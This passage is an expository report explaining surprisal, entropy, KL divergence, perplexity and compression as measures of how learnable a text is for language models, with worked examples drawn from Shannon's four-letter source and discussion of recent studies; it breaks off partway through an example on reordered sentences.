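# Surprisal as a Measure of Learnability, and Its Relation to Entropy and Compression

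## What do surprisal, entropy and learnability mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the program so that the pieces that actually come next get high probabilities. Surprisal measures how poorly the model predicted a piece, and it rises as the probability the model gave that piece falls. Developers usually call the average surprisal over a long text the loss, and they have long used it to compare models.

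A trained model's average surprisal on a text reflects both the randomness of the text and the shortcomings of the model. Some researchers infer that a text with lower average surprisal is more learnable. This is sometimes correct, but a very random text can still be easy to learn. Separating the two factors requires a few definitions, most of them from the mathematician Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

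### Tokens and held-out text

A language model predicts tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A separate procedure, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, give the example of the Czech verb *maluje* ("paints"), which a tokenizer might split into *ma* and *luje*. Their models predict each token from a vocabulary of 16,000.

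Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, write out the factorisation that ties this definition to next-token prediction. For a model q and a string of n tokens,

q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · q(end | x₁ … xₙ)

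The vertical bar means "given", and "end" is a special token that closes the string. Neural networks compute the factors on the right directly, one token at a time, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole string.

Researchers compute the score on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training text but was not used in training. A large enough model could memorise its training text and bring its surprisal on that text close to zero, so the score would be a very poor measure of how well it had learned the language. For example, Mayer Martins and colleagues train on 650,000 sentences of each language and hold out 5,000 for the final test.

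### Surprisal

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal of xₜ = −log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. If a model gives probability zero to a token that then occurs, the token's surprisal is infinite, which is one reason to build models that give every token a nonzero probability. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

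Why take the logarithm at all? Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add, and the surprisal of a whole text is simply the sum over its tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens N gives the average surprisal:

S = (1/N) Σ −log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Mayer Martins and colleagues score their models with this formula. A model that assigned equal probability to each of their 16,000 tokens would score about 14 bits per token on any text.

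### Entropy

Now replace the model's probabilities with the true ones. The average surprisal of a source under its own probabilities p is its entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

"Source" is the technical word for whatever produces the text, and the sum runs over everything it can produce. The simplest useful example comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the ones before. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is

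1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Shannon reached the formula by asking what a measure of uncertainty ought to satisfy. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, more outcomes should mean more uncertainty. And if someone breaks one choice into successive choices, the uncertainties of the stages, each weighted by how often that stage occurs, should add up to the original. The four-letter source shows the last requirement at work. Choosing between A and "not A" is an even choice, worth 1 bit. Half the time a further even choice follows, between B and "not B", and a quarter of the time yet another, between C and D. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. Shannon proved that only the logarithmic formula meets all the requirements, up to the choice of unit, but put little weight on the proof and held that the real justification lay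 in what the definition implies. (One implication is a limit on how far anyone can compress the source's output.)

Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. For a fixed number of outcomes, it is largest when all are equally likely. For four letters, this maximum is 2 bits.

The letters of real text are far from independent, so Shannon modeled a source as moving between states, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol. The entropy of the source per symbol, now known as the entropy rate, is the average of the entropies of these states, weighted by how often the source is in each. Shannon proved that the entropy rate can also be found from the statistics of the text alone, without knowing the states. It is the limit, as N grows, of the uncertainty about the next symbol when only the preceding N − 1 symbols are known. Extra context never raises this uncertainty on average,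 so it falls or stays level as N grows. If the four-letter source emitted every letter twice, as in AABBAACC, the letter frequencies would stay the same, and the entropy calculated from them alone would still be 1.75 bits. But every second letter would be certain, so the entropy rate would be half that, 0.875 bits per letter.

For texts that come as separate strings, such as sentences, the global entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole strings. Someya and colleagues show that dividing it by the mean string length plus one (for the end token) gives the average uncertainty about the next symbol when the full context is known.

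Another of Shannon's theorems links entropy, which is an average over probabilities, to the average surprisal of an actual text. If a source's statistics are the same throughout, nearly every long sequence has an average surprisal, under the true probabilities, very close to the entropy. Short sequences can deviate by chance. For example, the string AAAA from the four-letter source averages 1 bit per letter, well below the entropy of 1.75. Over 10,000 letters from that source, the typical deviation is less than 0.01 bits per letter.

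### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

In practice nobody scores a text with the true probabilities, because nobody has them. The text comes from p and the surprisals come from a model q. The expected score is then the cross-entropy of p and q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Average surprisal on held-out text estimates this number. We can compute the estimate without knowing p because the held-out text is a sample from p, so likelier outcomes tend to appear more often and count for more in the average. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (2021) uses the same method with character-level models and word lists, averaging surprisal over words kept out of training.

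How does cross-entropy relate to entropy? Write the surprisal under the model as the surprisal under the source plus a correction:

log₂ 1/q(x) = log₂ 1/p(x) + log₂ p(x)/q(x)

Averaging both sides over the source gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)/q(x)

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model. It can be called excess surprisal because it is the number of bits per token by which the model's surprisal exceeds the minimum the source allows.

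Suppose a model of the four-letter source has learned nothing and gives each letter probability 1/4.

| Letter | True probability | Surprisal under the source (bits) | Surprisal under the uniform model (bits) | Difference, weighted by true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | −0.125 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | −0.125 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |

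The uniform model has an average surprisal of 2 bits, and its excess surprisal is 0.25 bits. It has lower surprisal on C and D than the true probabilities would give, but only because it assigns those letters probability that should go to A, which occurs four times as often as either.

That trade is always a losing one, because the KL divergence is never negative. The proof is short, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets it as an exercise with a hint, Jensen's inequality. For a convex function (one whose curve bends upward, as −log does) the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Apply this to the ratio q(x)/p(x), averaging over the source:

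D(p‖q) = average of −log₂ q/p ≥ −log₂ (average of q/p)

The average of q/p is Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x), or the sum of q(x) over everything the source can produce. That sum is at most 1, so its negative logarithm is at least 0. The average of the negative logarithms is 0 only if the model's probabilities match the source's exactly. In the example, the ratios are 1/2, 1, 2 and 2. Their average, weighted by p, is 1, and the average of their negative logarithms is 0.25.

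A model can also score worse than one that treats all four letters as equally likely. If it assigns the correct probabilities in reverse order, so that A gets 1/8 and D gets 1/2, its score rises to 2.625 bits, which is 0.875 bits above the entropy.

The identity also holds for sequences. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) gives the per-token form, in which KL divergence divided by length equals cross-entropy minus entropy rate. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) breaks the same quantity into a sum over contexts, each weighted by how often the source reaches it. The probabilities of an artificial source are known, so researchers can use this sum to see which symbols or transitions account for a model's excess cross-entropy.

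With natural text, we can't tell from a model's score alone how far it is above the source's entropy. A score of 2 bits per letter is perfect if the source is a fair four-sided die, a quarter of a bit too high if it is Shannon's source, and 2 bits too high if the source only ever emits A. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that, without asking humans, we can't tell how much of a model's loss on a given word comes from the many ways a writer could have continued and how much comes from the model.

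A model's cross-entropy on a text is an upper bound on the text's entropy, apart from sampling error, because the excess of cross-entropy over entropy cannot be negative. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) takes the lowest average surprisal among the models it compares, about 0.71 bits per byte, as a rough estimate of the entropy of its texts. This estimate is good only if at least one of the models is already close to the source, which cannot be confirmed from the scores.

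### Perplexity

Many papers report perplexity instead of average surprisal. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits (or *e* raised to the average surprisal in nats, which gives the same number). The true probabilities of the four-letter source give a perplexity of 2^1.75, about 3.36, and the uniform model gives 2^2, or 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced four equally likely options at each step.

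Perplexity is easy to misread as a rate of correct guesses. Its reciprocal here is 1/3.36, or about 0.30, but someone who always bets on A is right half the time. Perplexity also obscures how average surprisal splits into entropy plus excess surprisal. Exponentiating turns that sum into a product, so the ratio 4/3.36 (which is 2^0.25) is meaningful but the difference 4 − 3.36 is not. Average surprisal, sometimes called log-perplexity, is therefore more convenient for separating the text's contribution from the model's.

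### Where the word "surprisal" comes from

Shannon used the terms information, choice, uncertainty and entropy. He borrowed "entropy" from statistical mechanics and credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. Edward Samson later introduced "surprisal" in a 1951 report for the Air Force Cambridge Research Center, and Myron Tribus used it in a 1961 book on thermodynamics. The term still has a physical sense in *Surprisals, from Excitation to Code*, a University of Missouri–St. Louis page that gives the unit as bits or joules per kelvin, depending on a constant, and calls KL divergence "net surprisal".

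The word reached language research through psychology. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, considered defining the mental effort of reading a word as its surprisal given the preceding words, under a probabilistic grammar. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, arrived at an equivalent theory by starting from the work a reader does in reallocating effort among competing interpretations of a sentence.

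These theories are about how hard a single word is for a reader who already knows the language. How hard a language is to learn is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse because they are described with the same terms.

### Three meanings of "learnable"

A *low final loss* is a poor definition of a text's learnability, although it is the easiest property to measure. On a long record of fair coin tosses, no model can get below 1 bit per toss on average, because the entropy is 1 bit per toss, the highest possible for a source with two symbols. Yet a model that gives each side probability 1/2 has learned the source completely.

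A text may also count as learnable if training leaves a *small gap* between model and source, meaning low excess surprisal. By this definition, the coin tosses are trivially easy. Measuring the gap requires knowing the source's entropy, so researchers usually build the source themselves. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) uses randomly generated probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between a finite number of states and emit symbols with fixed probabilities. It samples strings from an automaton, trains a neural model on them and measures the KL divergence between the automaton and the model. A lot of earlier work tested only whether a model could tell permitted strings from forbidden ones, which uses the language model as a classifier and discards most of what it computes.

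Someya and colleagues use the same measure in one of their experiments. They generate 225 automata and draw 20,000 training strings from each. They can calculate each automaton's entropy exactly, and they subtract it from the trained model's cross-entropy.

*Fast learning* means that a learner needs little data or computation before the gap becomes small. A simple learner can use the observed letter frequencies as its probabilities, with a small allowance for letters it has not yet seen. On the four-letter source, its expected excess surprisal after n letters is roughly 2.2/n bits, so about 0.02 bits after a hundred letters and 0.002 after a thousand. This approximation depends on the size of the alphabet, not on the entropy. A fair four-sided die has a higher entropy than Shannon's source but takes this learner about as long to learn.

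In this report, learnability means how small the gap between a given kind of model and the source becomes with a given amount of training data and computation. The definition includes the amount of data and computation because the gap after a hundred letters differs from the gap after a million, and any gap measured partway through training depends partly on how fast the model learns. Final loss and speed of learning come up again where an argument depends on them.

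### The claim to be tested

Mayer Martins and colleagues define computational learnability as how well a model captures the probability distribution of a language, which corresponds to a small gap between the model's average surprisal and the language's entropy. They measure only average surprisal, and explain, "Lower surprisal means that the model has captured more of the sequence structure". Their experiment compares texts that differ only in a fixed reordering of the words in each sentence. Because this reordering leaves the global entropy essentially constant, they attribute any change in surprisal to the model's sensitivity to word order.

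The identity shows why the condition matters. For two texts with average surprisals S₁ and S₂, entropies H₁ and H₂ per token, and excess surprisals D₁ and D₂,

S₁ − S₂ = (H₁ − H₂) + (D₁ − D₂)

If the entropies are equal, the first bracket is zero and the difference in surprisal is exactly the difference in excess. We don't need to know the entropy itself, which is very useful for natural language. If the entropies differ, the comparison can be wrong in either direction. Someya and colleagues give the same warning about cross-entropy and hold global entropy fixed when they compare altered versions of an English corpus.

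The identity alone does not justify interpreting excess surprisal as missed structure, because excess surprisal includes every kind of mismatch between model and source. The uniform model of Shannon's source loses 0.25 bits per letter because it lacks the letter frequencies. A model that knew the frequencies but faced the source that doubles every letter would lose 0.875 bits per letter because it lacks a rule about order. Only the second loss concerns the arrangement of the sequence. To interpret a difference in surprisal between two texts as a difference in captured structure, one has to know that their entropies are equal and what kind of regularity distinguishes them.

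## Why does lower surprisal mean better compression?

Any model that predicts text can also compress it, and a text's total surprisal under the model is almost exactly the size of the compressed file in bits. Excess surprisal is therefore the space a compressor wastes because its probabilities are wrong.

### The source coding theorem

A lossless compressor turns a text into a string of bits from which a decompressor can recover the text exactly. To save space on average, it must give short codes to likely texts and longer codes to unlikely ones. For Shannon's four-letter source, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 are ideal. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can read a stream of them without separators. Each codeword's length in bits equals its letter's surprisal, so the average length equals the entropy of 1.75 bits.

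According to Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy, because short codewords are scarce. If a code uses the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible bit strings. In general, a codeword of length ℓ uses up a fraction 2^−ℓ of them, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. We can therefore treat them as probabilities, q(x) = 2^−ℓ(x). The length of the codeword for x is then the surprisal of x under q, and the average length is the cross-entropy of p and q, which is never below the entropy. Every such code therefore defines a model of the source, and its average length exceeds the entropy by at least the KL divergence from the source to that model.

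By the same theorem, a code for long texts can also come as close to the entropy as we like. There are 2^20,000 possible sequences of 10,000 letters from the four-letter alphabet, but nearly all the probability falls on roughly 2^17,500 of them. Numbering those takes about 17,500 bits, or 1.75 bits per letter.

A code can store individual strings such as AAAA in far fewer bits than the average, but only by using more bits for other strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless compressor can shorten every n-bit string.

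### Arithmetic coding

Separate codewords fit Shannon's source exactly because every probability in it is a power of 1/2. A token with probability 0.99 has a surprisal of about 0.015 bits, but its own codeword takes at least one bit. Language models make many predictions this confident, and their probabilities change with every token. Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, handles both problems by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) calls it the standard way to turn a predictive model into a compressor.

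Suppose the text is ABC. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to the model's probabilities, so that A gets 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, C gets 3/4 to 7/8 and D gets the rest. It keeps the share of the letter that occurs and divides that share by the model's probabilities for the next letter. It repeats this until the end of the text.

| Letter | Probability | Interval kept | Width | Total surprisal (bits) |
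|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 22/64 to 23/64 | 1/64 | 6 |

Every binary fraction that begins 0.010110 lies in the final interval, so the encoder can output the six bits 010110. To decode them, a decompressor with the same model finds which letter's share contains the number, outputs A, divides A's share as the encoder did, and repeats. It also needs a stated length or an end token to know where to stop. A worse model that gave each of the three letters a probability of 1/8 would leave an interval of width 1/512, and the text would take about 9 bits.

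The final width is always the product of the probabilities, and picking out an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, so the code length is about the sum of the surprisals. Intervals rarely line up with binary fractions as well as they do here, which adds at most two bits to the code for the whole text. Limited numerical precision adds a little more, but *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes this as negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

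A careless implementation can still compress much less than the model's predictions allow. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, used a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. If the coder stores probabilities as whole-number counts out of 65,536, and every token must have a count of at least one, these minimum counts take up three quarters of the total regardless of what the model predicts. Tacconelli estimates the loss at about 2 bits per token when the model is confident. Raising the total count to about 16.8 million cuts this to 0.004 bits.

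The equivalence also works in reverse, since any compressor can serve as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, the compressor implicitly gives that letter a probability of about 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this method to make gzip, a common general-purpose compressor, complete photographs from their left halves. Neither gzip's completions nor a large language model's were coherent, but gzip's were much noisier.

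### Language models as compressors

In their main experiment, Delétang and colleagues compressed three files of one gigabyte each, containing Wikipedia text, grey patches of photographs and recorded speech. Their strongest model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). With arithmetic coding, it brought the Wikipedia text down to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for gzip. More surprisingly, a model trained mainly on text also beat formats designed for other media. Chinchilla reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, while the image format PNG managed 58.5% and the audio format FLAC 30.3%. (The paper's abstract has 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla, which disagree with its table of results.)

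Delétang and colleagues attribute this to Chinchilla's ability to learn a file's statistics from the few preceding kilobytes. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, did not have this ability. After training only on Wikipedia, it reduced Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. Its surprisal on the images averaged over 17 bits per byte, compared with 8 for a model that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability.

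The Wikipedia text dates from 2006, and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorization may partly explain the 8.3% figure. *Llamazip* (2025) proposes using compression to detect whether a document was in a model's training data. Newer tests therefore use newer text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tested compression on a megabyte of English news from 2026, published about a year after the Qwen3 models were released. Qwen3-14B compressed it to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip and 2.47 for zstd, a more modern compressor.

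*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on text from July 2026, partly to gauge their capability. Of the 25 models in the main comparison, Gemma-4-31B compressed the text most, to an average of 6.00% of its original size across 14 categories, or about 0.48 bits per byte. Its rate was 7.46% for news, 9.17% for English fiction and 3.16% for C++ code. *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking* (2026) likewise found that language models gain more over ordinary compressors on source code than on natural language. These differences alone do not show that code is easier to learn than fiction, because code may have less entropy per byte.

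Training a model further on text similar to what it will compress also improves compression. In *Understanding is Compression*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compressed European legal texts with the language model Llama 3 8B, before and after training it further on 64 megabytes of similar text. The training raised the ratio of original to compressed size by 38.4%. The same procedure raised the ratio by only 8.5% for medical abstracts.

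No lossless compressor can, on average, compress data below the entropy of its source. Li and colleagues describe their results as "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound", but they beat older compressors, whose cruder models have more excess surprisal. Tacconelli more carefully reports compressing *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* below entropies calculated from the frequencies of single bytes, pairs and triples. Those entropies account for at most two preceding bytes, so a predictor that uses more context can go below them without going below the entropy of the source.

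### What if the model has to be sent too?

All the language-model results so far leave out the size of the model. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, explain the problem with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice compresses a file with a neural network and sends it to Bob, who can't decode it without the network's weights. A fair total therefore has two parts:

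total length = length of the model + total surprisal of the data under the model

A *two-part code* consists of a description of the model (the decompressor) and the data encoded with it. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best model is the one that minimizes the total length of both parts. If the decompressor's length were not counted, it could contain the whole file and need no further bits. Testing on held-out text also prevents this.

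Counting the weights at two bytes per parameter changes the ranking of Delétang and colleagues' compressors completely. These are their sizes for the gigabyte of Wikipedia, as percentages of the original:

| Compressor | Data only | Data and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
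| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

To send a one-gigabyte file using Chinchilla, Alice would have to send 140 gigabytes, including the model itself. The small transformer gives the smallest total, but the comparison favors it because it was trained on the first tenth of the same file.

Which model gives the shortest total description depends on how much text there is to compress, as a rough calculation from Greene's figures shows. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes, or 4.8 billion bits, at one byte per parameter. If the model's size is included, the megabyte of news takes 4,801 bits per byte of text. If it is left out, the news takes 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for zstd. The model therefore saves 1.67 bits per byte, which makes up for its size after about 2.9 gigabytes of text. By the same arithmetic, the version with 4 billion parameters overtakes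 the smallest one at about 185 gigabytes, and the version with 14 billion overtakes that at about 1.4 terabytes. These estimates assume that each program would compress further news as well as it compressed this sample.

A well-chosen small model can beat standard compressors even when its weights count toward the compressed size. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained transformers of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of data and tested them on a gigabyte from different collections. Their best result on audio, including the weights, was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. The small models did not beat standard compressors on kinds of data absent from their training.

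Public competitions also count the decompressor. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same gigabyte of Wikipedia by the size of the compressed file plus the program needed to read it. As of March 2026, the leader was nncp at 107.3 megabytes, against 322.6 for gzip. With nncp, there are no weights to send because it trains its network while compressing, and the decompressor repeats the training. This takes nncp about 67 hours, while gzip runs in under two minutes. Chinchilla's compressed data would be only 24 megabytes smaller than the nncp total, not counting Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights.

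Not everyone accepts that the weights belong in the total. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) reports diverging views, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the cost becomes negligible once a model has compressed enough text. The answer depends on the purpose. If one fixed model scores two texts of the same length, its weights add the same amount to both totals and drop out of the difference. Someone asking how much regularity a single text contains can't ignore them, because the regularities are in the model. (A measure called epiplexity takes the length of the model, under a limit on computation, as the amount of learnable structure.)

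### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source and does not measure how short a description of one particular string could be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another.

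A million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits. Nearly every sequence of tosses also has a Kolmogorov complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. But the coin could come up heads every time, and a very short program could print that sequence, even though the coin's entropy would be unchanged. The first million binary digits of π also have a small Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Yet gzip would save nothing, because the digits repeat no more than coin tosses do.

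The two-part code connects the two ideas. An arithmetic decoder, a model q and a compressed file together make up a program that prints the text x. The shortest program can't be longer than this one, so

K(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + (length of a program for q) + constant

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity. Averaged over a source with simple probabilities, K comes out close to the entropy, because the best choice of q is the source itself and a short program can compute it. For a natural text, every compressor gives an upper bound on K. Nobody can say in general how far the bound is from the truth, since no program can compute K for every string.

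The corresponding ideal predictor is the Solomonoff predictor, which averages the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. On any text, its total surprisal exceeds that of any one of those programs by at most the program's length. Like K, it is uncomputable, and Li and colleagues regard large language models as approximations to it. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) turns the definition of K into a benchmark in which language models must compress a sequence by writing a short program that outputs it.

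### Does gzip predict how well a language model learns?

gzip runs in seconds and needs no training. If it could predict how a language model would fare on a set of data, developers could save a great deal of computation. It works by replacing strings that have already appeared within the last 32 kilobytes with references to them, and by giving frequent symbols shorter codewords. This captures literal repetition but not grammar or meaning.

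Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated six artificial datasets from probabilistic context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for expanding symbols into sequences at random. The simplest grammar had at most 6 rules and the most complex up to 10,000. gzip reduced the data from the simplest to 11% of its size and the data from the most complex to 61%. Pandey trained models with 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens from each, and fitted a standard formula for the loss:

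L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, ideally the entropy. The other two terms are the excess surprisal from too small a model and from too little data.

Both exponents fell as the data became harder to compress. Between the easiest and hardest of the five datasets with published fits, α fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and β from 1.31 to 0.14, so adding data reduced the excess much more slowly on the hardest dataset. The fitted exponents imply that the best use of ten times the computation is about 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as much data for the easiest dataset, but 1.6 times as many parameters and 6.3 times as much data for the hardest. The trend persisted when Pandey held the vocabulary at 300 tokens. Three quite different grammars with similar gzip ratios,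 between 0.32 and 0.40, showed no significant shift.

The exponents describe how fast the excess shrinks, but their relation to gzip may come from the number of rules, which grows along with the randomness in these grammars. A learner would need more data for 10,000 rules than for 6, regardless of how well gzip compressed the text. Coin tosses show that gzip can fail to predict learnability, since gzip can't compress them at all but a model learns them almost immediately.

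The fits also fail to isolate the entropy. Four of the five published values of E are negative, which is impossible for an entropy. They may be logarithms, because otherwise the values of A would make model size almost irrelevant. If they are, the value of −1,693 puts the entropy of a random grammar at practically zero. If E is wrong, some of the randomness has ended up in the terms that are supposed to measure learning. Pandey acknowledges that the work does not yet show that the result holds for real text.

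Greene also compressed *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented language. gzip needed 22% more bits per byte for the novel than for the news, while Qwen3-14B needed more than three times as many for the novel as for the news. gzip cannot use most of the patterns that make news predictable to a language model.

Later experiments have not found a simple rule either. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained models first on artificial data, produced by grids of cells that update according to local rules, and then on real text. For web text, the most useful artificial data still took up at least 50% of their original size after gzip compression. For code, the best range was 30–40%. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that an apparent link between gzip ratios and the answers models prefer disappeared on recalculation,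 because one variable had influenced both measurements. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) found that mixing gzip's output into the training data always made models worse at programming. Small changes to a text drastically alter its compressed version, so the output is effectively noise to a language model.

The way uncertainty falls as the context grows is a more promising predictor of how quickly a model learns a text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two exponents measured on the text, γ and δ. Given n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). To detect correlations between tokens n places apart, a model needs a number of training tokens proportional to n^(2δ). With P training tokens, the model can then use contexts up to a length proportional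 to P^(1/(2δ)), which leaves an excess surprisal proportional to P^(−γ/(2δ)). Small transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, followed the predicted kind of curve. A single gzip ratio doesn't measure γ or δ, so two texts that gzip compresses equally well can still differ in how quickly a model learns them.

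## When does a surprisal difference reflect structure rather than a change in entropy?

The difference in average surprisal between two texts is the difference in their entropies plus the difference in the model's excess surprisals, or in short:

ΔS = ΔH + ΔD

All three are per token. Only ΔD depends on how well the model learned the texts, and ΔH is often much larger.

A model that has learned fair coin tosses perfectly still scores 1 bit per toss, while a string that contains only the letter A has an entropy of 0. Surprisal can therefore rank two texts in the wrong order. Suppose a poorly trained model gives A a probability of only 0.8 on the constant string:

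| Text and model | Average surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Excess surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant string, learned perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant string, learned poorly | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Coin tosses, learned perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The poorly learned string still has the lower surprisal of the two texts.

Neural networks trained on less trivial sources show the same effect. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained transformers on an artificial source in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. They could calculate the source's entropy exactly and adjust how predictable it was. At two of their settings, the entropies were about 2.4 and 9.8 bits per token. At each model's best point in training, its excess surprisal was about 0.20 bits on the more predictable source and 0.19 bits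 on the more random one. The average surprisals differed by more than 7 bits, almost all of which came from the difference in entropy.

### Isolating excess surprisal

The easiest way to remove ΔH is to keep the text and change the model. Entropy belongs to the source, so it cancels when two models q and r score the same text:

S(q) − S(r) = D(q) − D(r)

The difference between q's surprisal and r's on the same text can rank the two models on that text, but it can't by itself rank texts. If r is much better than q, the difference also estimates q's excess surprisal. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only be too low, because r's own excess is never negative.

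Some methods for choosing training data rely on this difference. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) subtracts the loss of a second model, trained on separate data, from the loss of the model in training. The method skips examples where the difference is small. These include noisy examples, which have a high loss under both models, and examples the model has already mastered. *Rho-1* (2024) applies the same idea to single tokens, and *ssToken* (2025) describes its use in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). These methods compute a "reducible" or "excess" loss relative to the second model's loss, not the entropy. The second model in the 2022 work was small and often wrong. The difference can also be negative, unlike excess surprisal averaged over a source.

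Researchers who build the source themselves can calculate its entropy and subtract it, as Someya and colleagues did with their automata. Shin and Kim go a step further and divide the excess into three terms:

final loss = entropy + approximation + estimation + memorization

The approximation term is the loss above the source's entropy that remains when a model of that size has abundant data. The estimation term is the additional loss from having too little data, measured at the best point in training. The memorization term is the rise in held-out loss after that point, as the model keeps training on the same small corpus. This breakdown requires a source of known entropy, and such sources are far simpler than language.

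For natural text, whose entropy nobody knows, researchers can make ΔH zero by rewriting the text reversibly and training one model on each version.

### Why reversible rewriting preserves entropy

Suppose a source emits the string x with probability p(x), and a function f rewrites every string. The rewriting is reversible if f never turns two different strings into the same one. In that case the string f(x) appears exactly when the source emits x, so it also has probability p(x). The rewritten source has the same list of probabilities as the original, attached to different strings. Entropy depends only on the list:

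H(f(X)) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = H(X)

Someya and colleagues note that any one-to-one rewriting preserves global entropy. A rewriting that merges distinct strings lowers it. Lowercasing a text, for example, merges "Polish" with "polish". Mayer Martins and colleagues lowercase their text and remove its punctuation before making any of the reordered versions, so every version, including the original order, loses the same information.

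Researchers report surprisal per token, so the rewriting must also preserve the number of tokens. Entropy per token depends only on the global entropy and the mean string length, so it stays the same if every string keeps its length. A reversible rewriting that changes lengths can change it a great deal. For example, writing every letter twice, as in AABBAACC, roughly halves the entropy per token, although an ideal model would need the same number of bits for each string.

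For reorderings, the result holds for every single string as well as on average. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that a text's perplexity under its true probabilities is the same for any fixed order of its tokens. Each order multiplies a different set of conditional probabilities, but by the chain rule of probability the product is always the probability of the whole text. A source with three two-word sentences shows how this works:

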